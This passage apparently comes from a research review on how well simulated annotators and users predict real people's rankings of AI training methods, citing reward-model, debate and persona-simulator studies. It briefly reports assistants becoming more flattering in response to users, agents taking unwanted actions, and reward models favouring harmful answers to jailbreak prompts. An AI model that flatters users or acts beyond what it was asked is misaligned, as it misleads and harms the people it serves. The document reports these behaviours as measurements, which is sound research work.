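People also disagree because they like different answers. Suppose annotators of type X prefer method 1 to the reference on 70% of prompts and annotators of type Y do so on 40%, while method 2 wins 52% with both types. If a share $w$ of the annotators is type X, method 1's win rate is

$$0.70\,w + 0.40\,(1-w) = 0.40 + 0.30\,w.$$

One method leads the other by 58% to 52% when 60% of annotators are type X, and trails by 49% to 52% when 30% are. The order changes when the share of type X annotators, $w$, is 0.4. This can happen even if every annotator is perfectly consistent, and collecting more labels from the wrong mixture will not correct the order.

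A simulated pool can include both types but in the wrong shares. In AlpacaFarm's pool, each model's share depended on how many prompts the team gave it, not on how many people judge like that model. Adding uniform flips to the mixture leaves the crossing point at 40%, because the flips shrink both methods' win rates toward 50% in the same way. Tuning the flip rate therefore cannot compensate for wrong shares.

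### How a reward model adds up different tastes

The mixture matters in training too, because a reward model usually learns from which answer won without any record of who chose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule from the 18th century. In their version, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the available answers:

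$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $P(a\succ b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$.

The reason is fairly simple. Training adjusts each score $r(a)$ until no small change would reduce the loss. Leaving aside a small correction that keeps the scores finite, this happens when

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a\succ b)$$

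for every answer $a$. The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number that the annotators give it. Since the left side grows with $r(a)$, an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

As a result, the reward model may not favour the answer that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B. If the first group made up more than two thirds of the pool, A would score highest.

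Because of this, the choice of reference model can change which method wins. A method that optimizes the reward model perfectly will always answer B, which is the best choice against a reference model that gives the three answers equally often. But if the reference model always answers B, that method only ties, at 50%, while a method that stayed with A would win 60% of the time. In that case, optimizing harder would lower the win rate even though the reward model had learned the labels perfectly.

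Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if annotators' departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the learned order matches the order of average utility. Disagreement that depends on the answer can change the order. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot can mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have higher incomes and find this mildly annoying, losing 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the labels oppose it, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, because a label records only which answer won, not by how much.

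These results assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalize across prompts, so they follow the Borda rule only approximately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of mixing two sets of real human labels, one favouring helpful answers and the other favouring harmless ones. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

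They then trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, and ranked answers by the low end of that range. This lowered the rate from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Such a method needs disagreement in the labels. A simulation with one annotator who applies a single standard would produce little disagreement and probably miss the method's advantage. Variety among annotators can therefore affect a ranking, even though it had little effect on its own in AlpacaFarm.

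### Six imperfect teachers

B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, lets researchers study different kinds of imperfect feedback one at a time. Its simulated teachers compare short clips of a simulated robot, and a learning algorithm uses their preferences to infer what the robot should do. Each task has a known reward, so researchers can score the resulting behaviour exactly.

One program generates all six teachers. Given two clips, it does the following:

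1. If the total reward of both clips is below a threshold, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals are nearly equal, it declares a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, with a probability that depends on the clips' rewards.
4. It flips that preference with probability $\epsilon$.

The probability in the third step is

$$P(\text{clip } i \succ \text{clip } j) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,\big(r^i_t - r^j_t\big)\right),$$

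where $r^i_t$ is clip $i$'s reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of a clip. A high $\beta$ makes the teacher consistent, and a $\gamma$ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip. Each teacher other than the oracle changes one setting:

| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward | $\beta\to\infty$ |
| Stochastic | Errs more often when the clips are close | $\beta = 1$ |
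| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
| Skipping | Declines to compare two poor clips | Skip threshold above 0 |
| Indifferent | Calls similar clips equal | Tie threshold above 0 |
| Short-sighted | Judges mainly by the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

The short-sighted teacher puts about half the weight on the last seven steps of a 50-step clip. The skipping and tie thresholds rise as the robot improves, so the teachers that use them become more demanding.

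Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO learns a reward model from preferences and trains the robot with PPO, which uses only recent experience. PEBBLE reuses old experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. Normally, only PEBBLE has a practice phase before any feedback, in which the robot explores varied movements. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave both algorithms this phase and the same rule for choosing which clips to compare.

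PEBBLE did better on most of the tasks, especially the robot-arm tasks, and Lee and colleagues mention no teacher that favoured PrefPPO. The teacher did affect how well the algorithms worked. Both often did poorly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers, the two that give wrong labels at random. On the harder, four-legged walking task, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the oracle, perhaps because they don't force a choice between nearly identical clips. Softening the labels to allow for errors, a common remedy, helped only slightly.

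The researchers also used the four-legged robot to compare ways of choosing which clips to show the teacher. Choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about worked best. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible did no better than choosing at random. The robot learned more from uncertain pairs even with the indifferent teacher, which called more of them ties because they tend to be close. Again, Lee and colleagues report no teacher that changed the ranking of these selection methods.

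This is mildly encouraging for rankings made with imperfect teachers. But only two algorithms were compared, and they were far apart on the robot-arm tasks, so the result is weak evidence about methods that perform similarly. A 10% error rate is also modest, and each teacher has only one weakness, whereas a person may have several at once.

### Scripted teachers and crowds

All six teachers judge by the task's own reward, and people may judge by something else. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* concludes that researchers shouldn't treat human and scripted preferences as interchangeable. The driving tasks in Yuan and colleagues' Uni-RLHF suggest that the difference isn't mainly random error. For a left-turn task, worked examples and screening raised crowdworkers' agreement with expert labels to 98%, so few of those labels were likely to be random mistakes.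 Yet driving policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained on a scripted teacher's labels. The crowd-trained policies also drove more conservatively and followed the rules more closely.

Their walking and running tasks provided the most striking case of misordered methods, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.37 between the scripted and crowd rankings. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, later trained the same six combinations again on the same crowd labels, which gives a rough idea of how much of that disagreement was chance:

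| Method | Crowd labels, original | Crowd labels, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 71.8 | 51.8 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.1 | 71.5 |
| CQL, transformer | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| TD3BC, simple network | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.1 | 52.4 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.54, although they come from the same human labels. Most of the difference comes from TD3BC with a transformer, which fell from second to fifth. On one hopping task, its score dropped from 99 to 22. Even a perfect simulator would be unlikely to match a human ranking this unstable, so a correlation of 0.37 is weaker evidence against the simulator than it first appears.

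Even in the repeat, however, the scripted teacher's ranking has a correlation of about zero with the crowd ranking. The scripted teacher's winner, TD3BC with a simple network, dropped from fifth of six in the original crowd ranking to last in the repeat. Chance in training is therefore unlikely to explain that method's failure on human labels, though it may well explain the original success of TD3BC with a transformer.

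## Do simulated users and real people rank the same methods in the same order?

The scripted teachers in control tasks apply one formula to every comparison. A language model can instead simulate a particular person, with that person's age, country and stated tastes, and hold a whole conversation before making a judgment. A few studies have tested the same methods with both real people and simulations of this kind.

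### Four assistants and 530 people

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to a range of language models for a dataset called PRISM. They rated the answers and described how they wanted an assistant to behave. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, from 52 countries, to compare four models:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it
- a prompted model, which reads a description of the user before the conversation starts
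- a pooled model, which is the generic model after DPO training on everyone's 2023 preferences
- a personal model, trained on the same data, but with ten extra vectors learned for each person that act like additional words in front of that person's prompts

Each participant talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, in four conversations on different themes. They picked a favourite after the first reply. After at least two minutes of conversation, they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100 and said what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

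| Model | Favourite after first reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Training on human preferences helped, but describing the user in the prompt made the model less popular than the generic model. The gap between the two trained models is the least certain result. The personal model's lead of 1.46 rating points was statistically significant, but the difference in the final rankings was not (p = 0.31).

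Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and self-described values and preferences. To compare the simulated rankings with the human ones, they estimated each model's overall strength separately from each set, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings.

| What GPT-4o did | Pearson correlation with people | Pairs in the wrong order |
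|---|---|---|
| Ranked the models from the person's real transcripts | 0.99 | Personal and pooled |
| Held its own conversations, then ranked | 0.98 | None |
| Did the same, starting from the person's real first message | 0.95 | Generic and prompted |

The simulation with the highest correlation put the wrong model first, if the human order of the top two is right. This error is minor because people rated those two models almost equally. Reversing the generic and prompted models is more serious because people preferred the generic one on all four measures. The simulation that began with real messages made this second error, which is odd, so chance may have played a part.

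Four models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.99 is roughly 0.6 to almost 1, using a standard approximation. A simulator that ordered four models at random would also match the human ranking, or differ only by swapping two neighbours, one time in six (4 of 24 orders).

The experiment has two other limits. None of the four models was trained on simulated preferences, so it tests GPT-4o only as a judge. All three simulations used the participants' profiles, so they don't show whether GPT-4o ranked the models any better with 530 varied personas than it would have without them.

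### Good averages from poor individual predictions

GPT-4o was much worse at predicting what a particular person would say. Kirk and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which averages 0 for random guesses. The standard they used was people's own consistency, meaning how well each person's ranking of four conversations matched the order implied by their ratings of the same conversations.

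| Compared with the person's ranking | Mean tau | Share of pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, real transcripts | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |

Judging the last simulation by the human standard is a little unfair, because a person who held four new conversations might also change their mind. But the odds that Kirk and colleagues estimated imply that people ranked the personal model first in about a third of trials, so a program that always named the personal model would have found the favourite about as often as GPT-4o did in its own conversations.

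Such weak predictions can still produce the right average order because the comparison covered 1,855 trials. The simulator needs only a slight bias toward the more popular model in each trial, as long as its other errors don't favour any one method.

In its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best only 7.2% of the time. People showed only a mild preference for the last position. The researchers shuffled the positions in every trial, so each model benefited equally often and the bias acted much like label noise. With a fixed order, that 38-point difference could have outweighed the real differences between the models.

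Errors about individuals matter more when comparing the closest pair, the pooled and personal models, because they learned from the same data and differ in whether they adapt to the user. A simulator that has little information about a person's tastes is unlikely to judge well whether an answer suits that person. When GPT-4o did rank the personal model first, it may have been responding to something other than how well the answers suited the user.

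### Similar tastes, different conversations

Simulated users and real people probably agree in part because both prefer long answers. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic one and about 355 for the two trained models. Ranking by length alone would put the two trained models in a tie for first, the generic model third and the prompted model last, which is nearly the human order.

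People preferred longer answers, and GPT-4o's preference for them was about as strong. After adjusting for length, the personal model's rating lead over the generic model fell from 5.78 to 3.26 points, and the prompted model's deficit fell from 3.61 to 1.96. Comparing methods that produce answers of similar length would be a harder test for the simulator.

The conversations were less alike. Simulated users tended to bring up familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, while topics such as abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and recent news came almost entirely from real people. An automatic grader scored real users' messages 7.28 out of 10 for naturalness and simulated ones 2.27. Simulated users also flattered the assistant much more than real users did.

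A flattering message from the user tended to make the assistant's next reply more flattering in the human conversations but less flattering in the simulated ones. A method that encourages flattery over a long conversation could therefore look quite different in simulation, although this didn't change the ranking of these four models much.

Simulators seem to be less accurate in other settings too when they have to play the user. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on maths problems or documents with nine off-the-shelf assistants. When GPT-4o only rated the real conversations, the Spearman correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. When it also played the user, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.70, even with user profiles drawn from the real conversations.

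Each of those correlations covers 27 groups, and each group is one assistant at one difficulty level or on one type of document. As with the robot vision networks, pooling tasks this way probably overstates how well the simulator ranks the assistants themselves.

### A benefit that appeared only in simulation

Gröner and Chiou (2026) reached a less encouraging result in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*. They studied a system that summarizes articles for a user, who then edits each summary to suit an audience such as young children or busy managers. A good system should learn from these edits so that later summaries need fewer changes.

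The comparison covered three methods. The baseline doesn't learn from the user's edits. In-context learning shows the model the user's last five edits as examples. Rolling preferences has the model keep an updated list of what it infers about the user's taste from each edit. The score was the similarity between each summary and the user's edited version.

In the simulation, GPT-4o wrote the summaries and played the users. Each method went through 20 articles, with three runs for each of four audiences. Both learning methods beat the baseline after one edited example, then stopped improving.

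The human experiment used ten articles and two audiences. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, of whom 64 finished. They excluded 18 who finished in under five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, which left 30 people in groups of 8 to 13. Summaries from the baseline and from in-context learning needed about as much editing at the end as at the start.

Rolling preferences did improve significantly (p = 0.003), but Gröner and Chiou don't trust this result. People in that group seemed to have just cut sentences, which keeps the edited text similar to the original. The method's longer loading times may also have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither learning method was worth the extra computation. Adding back the 16 people with unchanged first summaries did not change the pattern.

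With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, a test with 13 people would probably have detected an improvement as large, relative to its spread, as in-context learning showed in simulation, but would have missed an improvement half that size about half the time. The tests also differed, since the simulation compared methods with the baseline while the human analysis compared each group's first and last summaries. So the study is better evidence that the simulation exaggerated the benefit than that people get no benefit.

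Gröner and Chiou's explanation is that GPT-4o's writing styles were "more extreme and more consistent" than people's. The texts it edited for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's, and were easier to read. People often deleted only a few sentences, which revealed little about their taste. GPT-4o rewrote summaries so readily that the researchers had to make it check first whether a summary needed changing. GPT-4o also had to infer preferences it had expressed itself, which may have been easier than inferring a stranger's.

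This kind of exaggeration favours methods that learn preferences, because they benefit greatly from a user whose preferences are strong and steady, while other methods don't benefit at all. Using four audiences didn't prevent this, because the simulated users differed from one another but each was still steadier than a person. Making each user's edits less consistent would have been a more relevant form of randomization than adding more kinds of user.

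*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that personalisation helped with both synthetic users and real people, but again helped less with people. The study trained a model on synthetic preferences to infer a user's tastes from a few of their past choices. The model's answers beat unpersonalised ones 87% of the time with synthetic users and 70% with real people. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 87% is an average over three kinds of task and people judged only one of them.

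### Human and model judges of debates

Research on debate offers another paired comparison. Its purpose is to help judges give accurate feedback on questions where the models know more than they do. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about stories that the judges could not read. In a debate, two copies of a model that has read the story defend opposite answers. In the alternative, called consultancy, one copy defends a single answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right this often:

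| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| No help | 60% | 48% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 people, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The methods rank in the same order for human and model judges, but the gaps between them differ in size. Consultancy helped people a lot and the model judge only a little, possibly because the consultant used whichever of 16 drafts GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, so a misleading consultant's arguments had already been selected to persuade it.

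Khan and colleagues also tested finer differences between methods, on which human and model judges disagreed. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not affect human judges' accuracy but lowered model judges' accuracy.

Model judges gave a debater based on Claude 2.1 an Elo rating 139 points higher than one based on GPT-3.5, which means it should win about 69% of debates between the two. But when people judged debates by each model, they found the right answer at very similar rates. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models are persuaded by different things. The evidence is indirect, because it doesn't measure which debater people preferred.

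*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the main comparison with claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They were right in 70.1% of 448 debate sessions and 60.0% of 448 consultancy sessions. All four kinds of simulated judge were also more accurate with debate: plain GPT-4o, the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o playing the human judges, with or without the debaters knowing whom it was playing.

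As in PRISM-X, agreement on single judgements was much weaker. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person in only 52 to 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

Adding personas did not bring GPT-4o's scores closer to those of people. Without personas, GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates, almost exactly as often as people were. With personas, it was right in 77 to 79%. Personas did raise GPT-4o's agreement with individual people in consultancy, from 52% to 65%, but not in debate.

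With only two methods, a random guess gets the order right half the time. The human result also depended on the judges' views. Debate led by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but by only 4.7 among sceptics, a lead that could be due to chance.

### Comparing the cases by the size of the human gap

The studies use different scales, so their gaps are only loosely comparable.

| Comparison | Gap with people | Result in simulation |
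|---|---|---|
| Debate over consultancy, Khan and colleagues | 10 points of accuracy | Same order, larger gap |
| Debate over consultancy, Rahman and colleagues | 10 points of accuracy | Same order with all four simulated judges |
| Trained models over generic, Kirk and colleagues | 4.3 and 5.8 rating points | Same order in all three simulations |
| Generic over prompted, Kirk and colleagues | 3.6 rating points | Same order in two of three |
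| Personal over pooled, Kirk and colleagues | 1.5 rating points | Same order in two of three |
| Questioning the debaters or not, Khan and colleagues | None | Questioning did worse |
| Two weaker debaters, Khan and colleagues | Little or none | 139 Elo points apart |
| Learning from edits or not, Gröner and Chiou | No reliable gain | Clear gain |

Simulated users ranked methods in the same order as real people whenever people showed a large difference between them, but became unreliable when the difference was small. The two pairs that were reversed in AlpacaFarm were also close in human judgements. Some of this unreliability is unavoidable, because two methods have no correct order if people don't prefer either one.

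In the last two rows of the table, the gap looked large in simulation but people showed little sign of it, so a researcher who sees a clear win in simulation can't assume a clear win with people. But simulation doesn't always produce a false gap. Dou and colleagues found that people rated most of nine assistants about equally for help with documents, apart from two weak ones. When the researchers then tested 18 assistants with simulated users on the same kind of task, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10.

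Simulated users and real people may rank methods differently when one method can take advantage of something peculiar to the simulator. Learning from edits benefits from an unusually consistent user, and a debater can win over model judges with arguments that don't work on people. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both resemble what happened in AlpacaFarm, where best-of-n sampling did too well with a single consistent annotator.

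The writing-style study also differs from PRISM-X and the debate studies, where only the judge changed. In the writing task, the methods both learned from simulated edits and were scored by them, so it was a small version of the full two-pipeline comparison. Its consistent simulated users gave a misleading result, whereas AlpacaFarm's deliberately noisy annotators ranked the trained methods correctly. This would fit with human-like inconsistency helping rankings carry over, but the evidence is only suggestive because the two studies differ in many other ways.

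## Does giving simulated users varied personas produce assistants that people prefer?

Persona sampling is the closest conversational counterpart to domain randomization. A developer writes several descriptions of users, such as one in a hurry and one who types carelessly, and draws one at random for each simulated conversation. An assistant trained on the mixture should cope with more kinds of people, much as a robot trained on many floors should cope with a new one. Kirk and colleagues gave their simulated users 530 different profiles but used them only to judge finished models, so their study doesn't show whether varied users are better to train on.

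In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training the same assistant against several user simulators and keeping everything else the same.

### One assistant, four simulated users

The assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In each training conversation, it answered up to five messages from a simulated user, whose goal came from a real conversation. Two other language models then scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The assistant was trained with GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO that runs several conversations from the same starting point and makes the assistant's responses in the best-scoring ones more likely.

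All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- a plain role-player, prompted to act as a user with the given goal
- a role-player with real openings, which takes its first message from a real conversation and writes the rest itself
- a persona role-player, which also starts from a real message but follows a randomly drawn persona
- a fine-tuned simulator, which starts from a real message too, and which learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI models

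The small pool of personas consisted of the default user, users who ask for impossible things or wander off topic, users in a hurry, and careless typists. Each persona stayed fixed for a whole conversation, just as a robot simulator keeps friction fixed for an episode. The personas changed what the user wrote but not the scoring instructions, so the experiment did not randomize the standard of judgement.

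The main automatic test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat. The assistant writes the next reply, and three language models not used in training check it against that conversation's list of requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more of the requirements, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench win rate over untrained assistant | Win rate over untrained assistant with people |
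|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% | not tested |
| Persona role-player | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Most of the persona version's advantage over the plain role-player came from the real opening messages. Adding personas raised the win rate by only another 1.4 points. In a direct comparison, the persona-trained assistant beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. When Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an even smaller assistant, the persona-trained version won 52.2% of the time. The average of the two win rates is about 51.6%, give or take two points, so these personas helped slightly or not at all, though a larger pool of personas might have helped more.

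### What people compared

For the human test, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two assistants. They saw both replies side by side for at least five turns, chose the better one each time and continued from it. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 58.1% of the time and the one trained with the plain role-player 57.3% of the time. The assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement.

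Suh and colleagues did not include the persona-trained assistant in this study, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer that assistant. People compared two other assistants with the untrained one, and both had smaller leads than on WildBench. If the persona version fell on a straight line between those two, its 61.3% on WildBench would correspond to about 54% with people. This is only a guess, because the tasks differed. A human test of the same size would have a margin of error of about four points either way, so it could easily miss a gain that small.

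### Why variety was not enough

After the assistant gives a reply $a_t$ in a conversation $o_t$, the user decides how the conversation continues:

$$o_{t+1} \sim P_{\text{user}}(\,\cdot \mid o_t, a_t).$$

In a conversation, the user determines the transition probabilities, which are also what roboticists change when they randomize a simulator's physics. A language model prompted to play the user tends to write clear, cooperative and predictable messages, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. An assistant trained with the simulated user therefore encounters only a narrow range of conversations.

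Drawing personas at random replaces one predictable user with a mixture of several. With $K$ equally likely personas and a fixed assistant, the chance of any kind of conversation $E$ is

$$P_{\text{mix}}(E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k(E).$$

This average can't exceed the largest of the individual probabilities. If people often do something that every persona almost never does, the mixture almost never does it either, and the coverage condition from robotics fails. For example, Suh and colleagues found that the role-playing simulators hardly ever ended the conversation when the real user had ended it, while the fine-tuned simulator usually did.

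Even the default role-player had instructions to be vague, make occasional mistakes and minimize effort, so the instructions were not the obvious problem. Using a stronger model to play the personas didn't solve the problem either. With the newer Qwen3 models, the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one was 60.0% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 63.3% for the 32-billion version, close to the original 61.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a typical user.

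Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. With simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons with the untrained one. The contrast with role-playing simulators is a little less sharp when assistants from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter simulators are compared directly. The assistant from the larger simulator won 56.8% of the time with fine-tuned simulators, and 53.3% with Qwen3 role-players, which shows that the role-players also benefited slightly from size. Still, the smallest fine-tuned simulator produced an assistant with a better WildBench result than the largest role-player did.

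### Meeting an unfamiliar user

Personas helped more when the test used a simulator that the assistant had not met in training. Suh and colleagues paired each trained assistant with every simulator, and with a second fine-tuned simulator that had learned from later WildChat conversations. The two judges from training scored the results, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Trained with plain role-player | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
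|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with either fine-tuned simulator, the persona-trained assistant scored 2.1 points higher than the one trained with real openings alone, a difference well outside the margins of error. Domain randomization is meant to produce this kind of gain. But with the second fine-tuned simulator, which none of the assistants had trained with, the persona-trained assistant still scored six points lower than the one trained on human-like messages.

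The table also shows how the choice of simulated user affects a ranking. The plain role-player ranked the assistant trained with it above the persona-trained one. The persona role-player and both fine-tuned simulators ranked all of the assistants in the same order as WildBench. This is mildly encouraging for randomized simulators, but it was an easy test for the persona role-player. Any bias toward the assistant trained with it would have moved that assistant toward the top, and WildBench already ranked that assistant second.

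### Fitting personas to real conversations

A developer can use real conversations to choose personas if hand-written ones miss how people behave. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) have a language model repeatedly revise a program that writes personas. They keep versions that produce simulated users a classifier rates as human-like and that cover the range of real behaviour. Both measures rely on 19 conversation features, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back.

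Let $H$ be the set of feature vectors from real conversations and $F$ the set from the personas. The coverage score starts from the distance between the two sets:

$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert.$$

The first term grows when real users have no similar persona, and the second grows when personas resemble no real user. Coverage is $1-\text{err}/2d$, with a minimum of zero, where $d$ is the average distance between two real conversations.

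| Simulated users | Retail customer service | Coding | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Ten personas from one prompt | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Ten evolved personas | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Small groups of real people | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Asking a model for ten different personas barely improved coverage in customer service and reduced it in coding. The evolved personas came much closer to real groups. In a blind test, 16 judges labelled the evolved simulated users human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real users, compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator.

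However, the coverage score measures only how close each real user is to the nearest persona and each persona to the nearest real user. It doesn't measure whether each kind of user is as common among the personas as among real people, and getting these proportions wrong can reverse a ranking.

Chopra and colleagues tested the resulting assistants with people. They fine-tuned one customer-service agent on conversations with the standard simulator and another on a mixture that included evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 participants, the persona-trained agent completed the task 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of its chats, versus 18.6% for the other.

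The seven-point gain in task success has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, even if every chat counts as independent. An analysis that compared chats on the same task was more favourable, putting the odds of success about twice as high with the persona-trained agent. But the setup may have helped that agent. Participants wrote their own messages, but they saw suggestion cards with one cooperative option and one that resisted or questioned the agent. These cards encouraged the kind of friction that the personas were designed to produce.

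The comparison agent was trained without personas, and Chopra and colleagues didn't test one trained on ordinary prompted personas. The result is therefore modest evidence that human-fitted personas help real users, but the benefit could come from fitting the personas to people or from having more variety.

### Randomizing tools instead of users

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to the text read by agents that mostly call software tools. Its training examples contain typing errors, reworded requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool names or descriptions. The judge is a fixed program that checks whether the agent made the correct call, and no people rate the results.

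A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 16 kinds of variation and a model given the same training on clean examples were both about 64% accurate on clean tasks. On altered tasks, the model trained on variation was 46.3% accurate, compared with 40.4% for the model trained on clean examples.

Part of the improvement carried over to faults absent from training, such as a tool that times out or returns an error. These faults lowered the clean-trained model's accuracy by 31.5 points and the randomized model's by 23.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to persistence, because the randomized model gave up less often after an error.

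Training on the kind of variation found in the test still helped more than training on other kinds. On tasks with misleading tool names and descriptions, the model trained on clean data was right 18.8% of the time. Training on only the other kinds of variation raised this to 23.0%, while including misleading names and descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3%. But randomized training brought no improvement on tasks with duplicate tools, even though the training examples included them.

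Testing under these variations also changed how some methods compared. LoopTool and MUA-RL are two methods for training tool-using agents, and their 32-billion-parameter versions both build on Qwen3 models. LoopTool led MUA-RL by 9.6 points on clean tasks but trailed by 1.9 on altered ones. The small deficit could be chance, but LoopTool's large lead did not carry over to the altered tasks. Without results from real deployments, we can't tell which comparison better predicts performance there.

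### Simulators that learn from people

Suh and colleagues trained their fine-tuned simulator to predict the user's next message. Two other projects use more elaborate training, on the grounds that copying people's words is not enough.

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to infer a person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and communication style before it writes a reply. They tested it with 111 people, who each answered a Reddit post and then compared their answer with those of three simulators. Participants judged HumanLM's answer the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. They did not use an assistant trained with the simulator.

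On the project's benchmark of real replies, including news comments, book reviews and emails, simulators fine-tuned to copy people's replies did worst. They picked up people's tone but often took the opposite position. Plain fine-tuning succeeded in Suh and colleagues' study, but the two studies use simulators for different purposes. Wu and colleagues want to predict a particular person's opinion in a particular case. Training an assistant mainly requires a realistic range of users, which a simulator can provide even if it is wrong about many individuals. PRISM-X similarly produced good average rankings from poor individual predictions.

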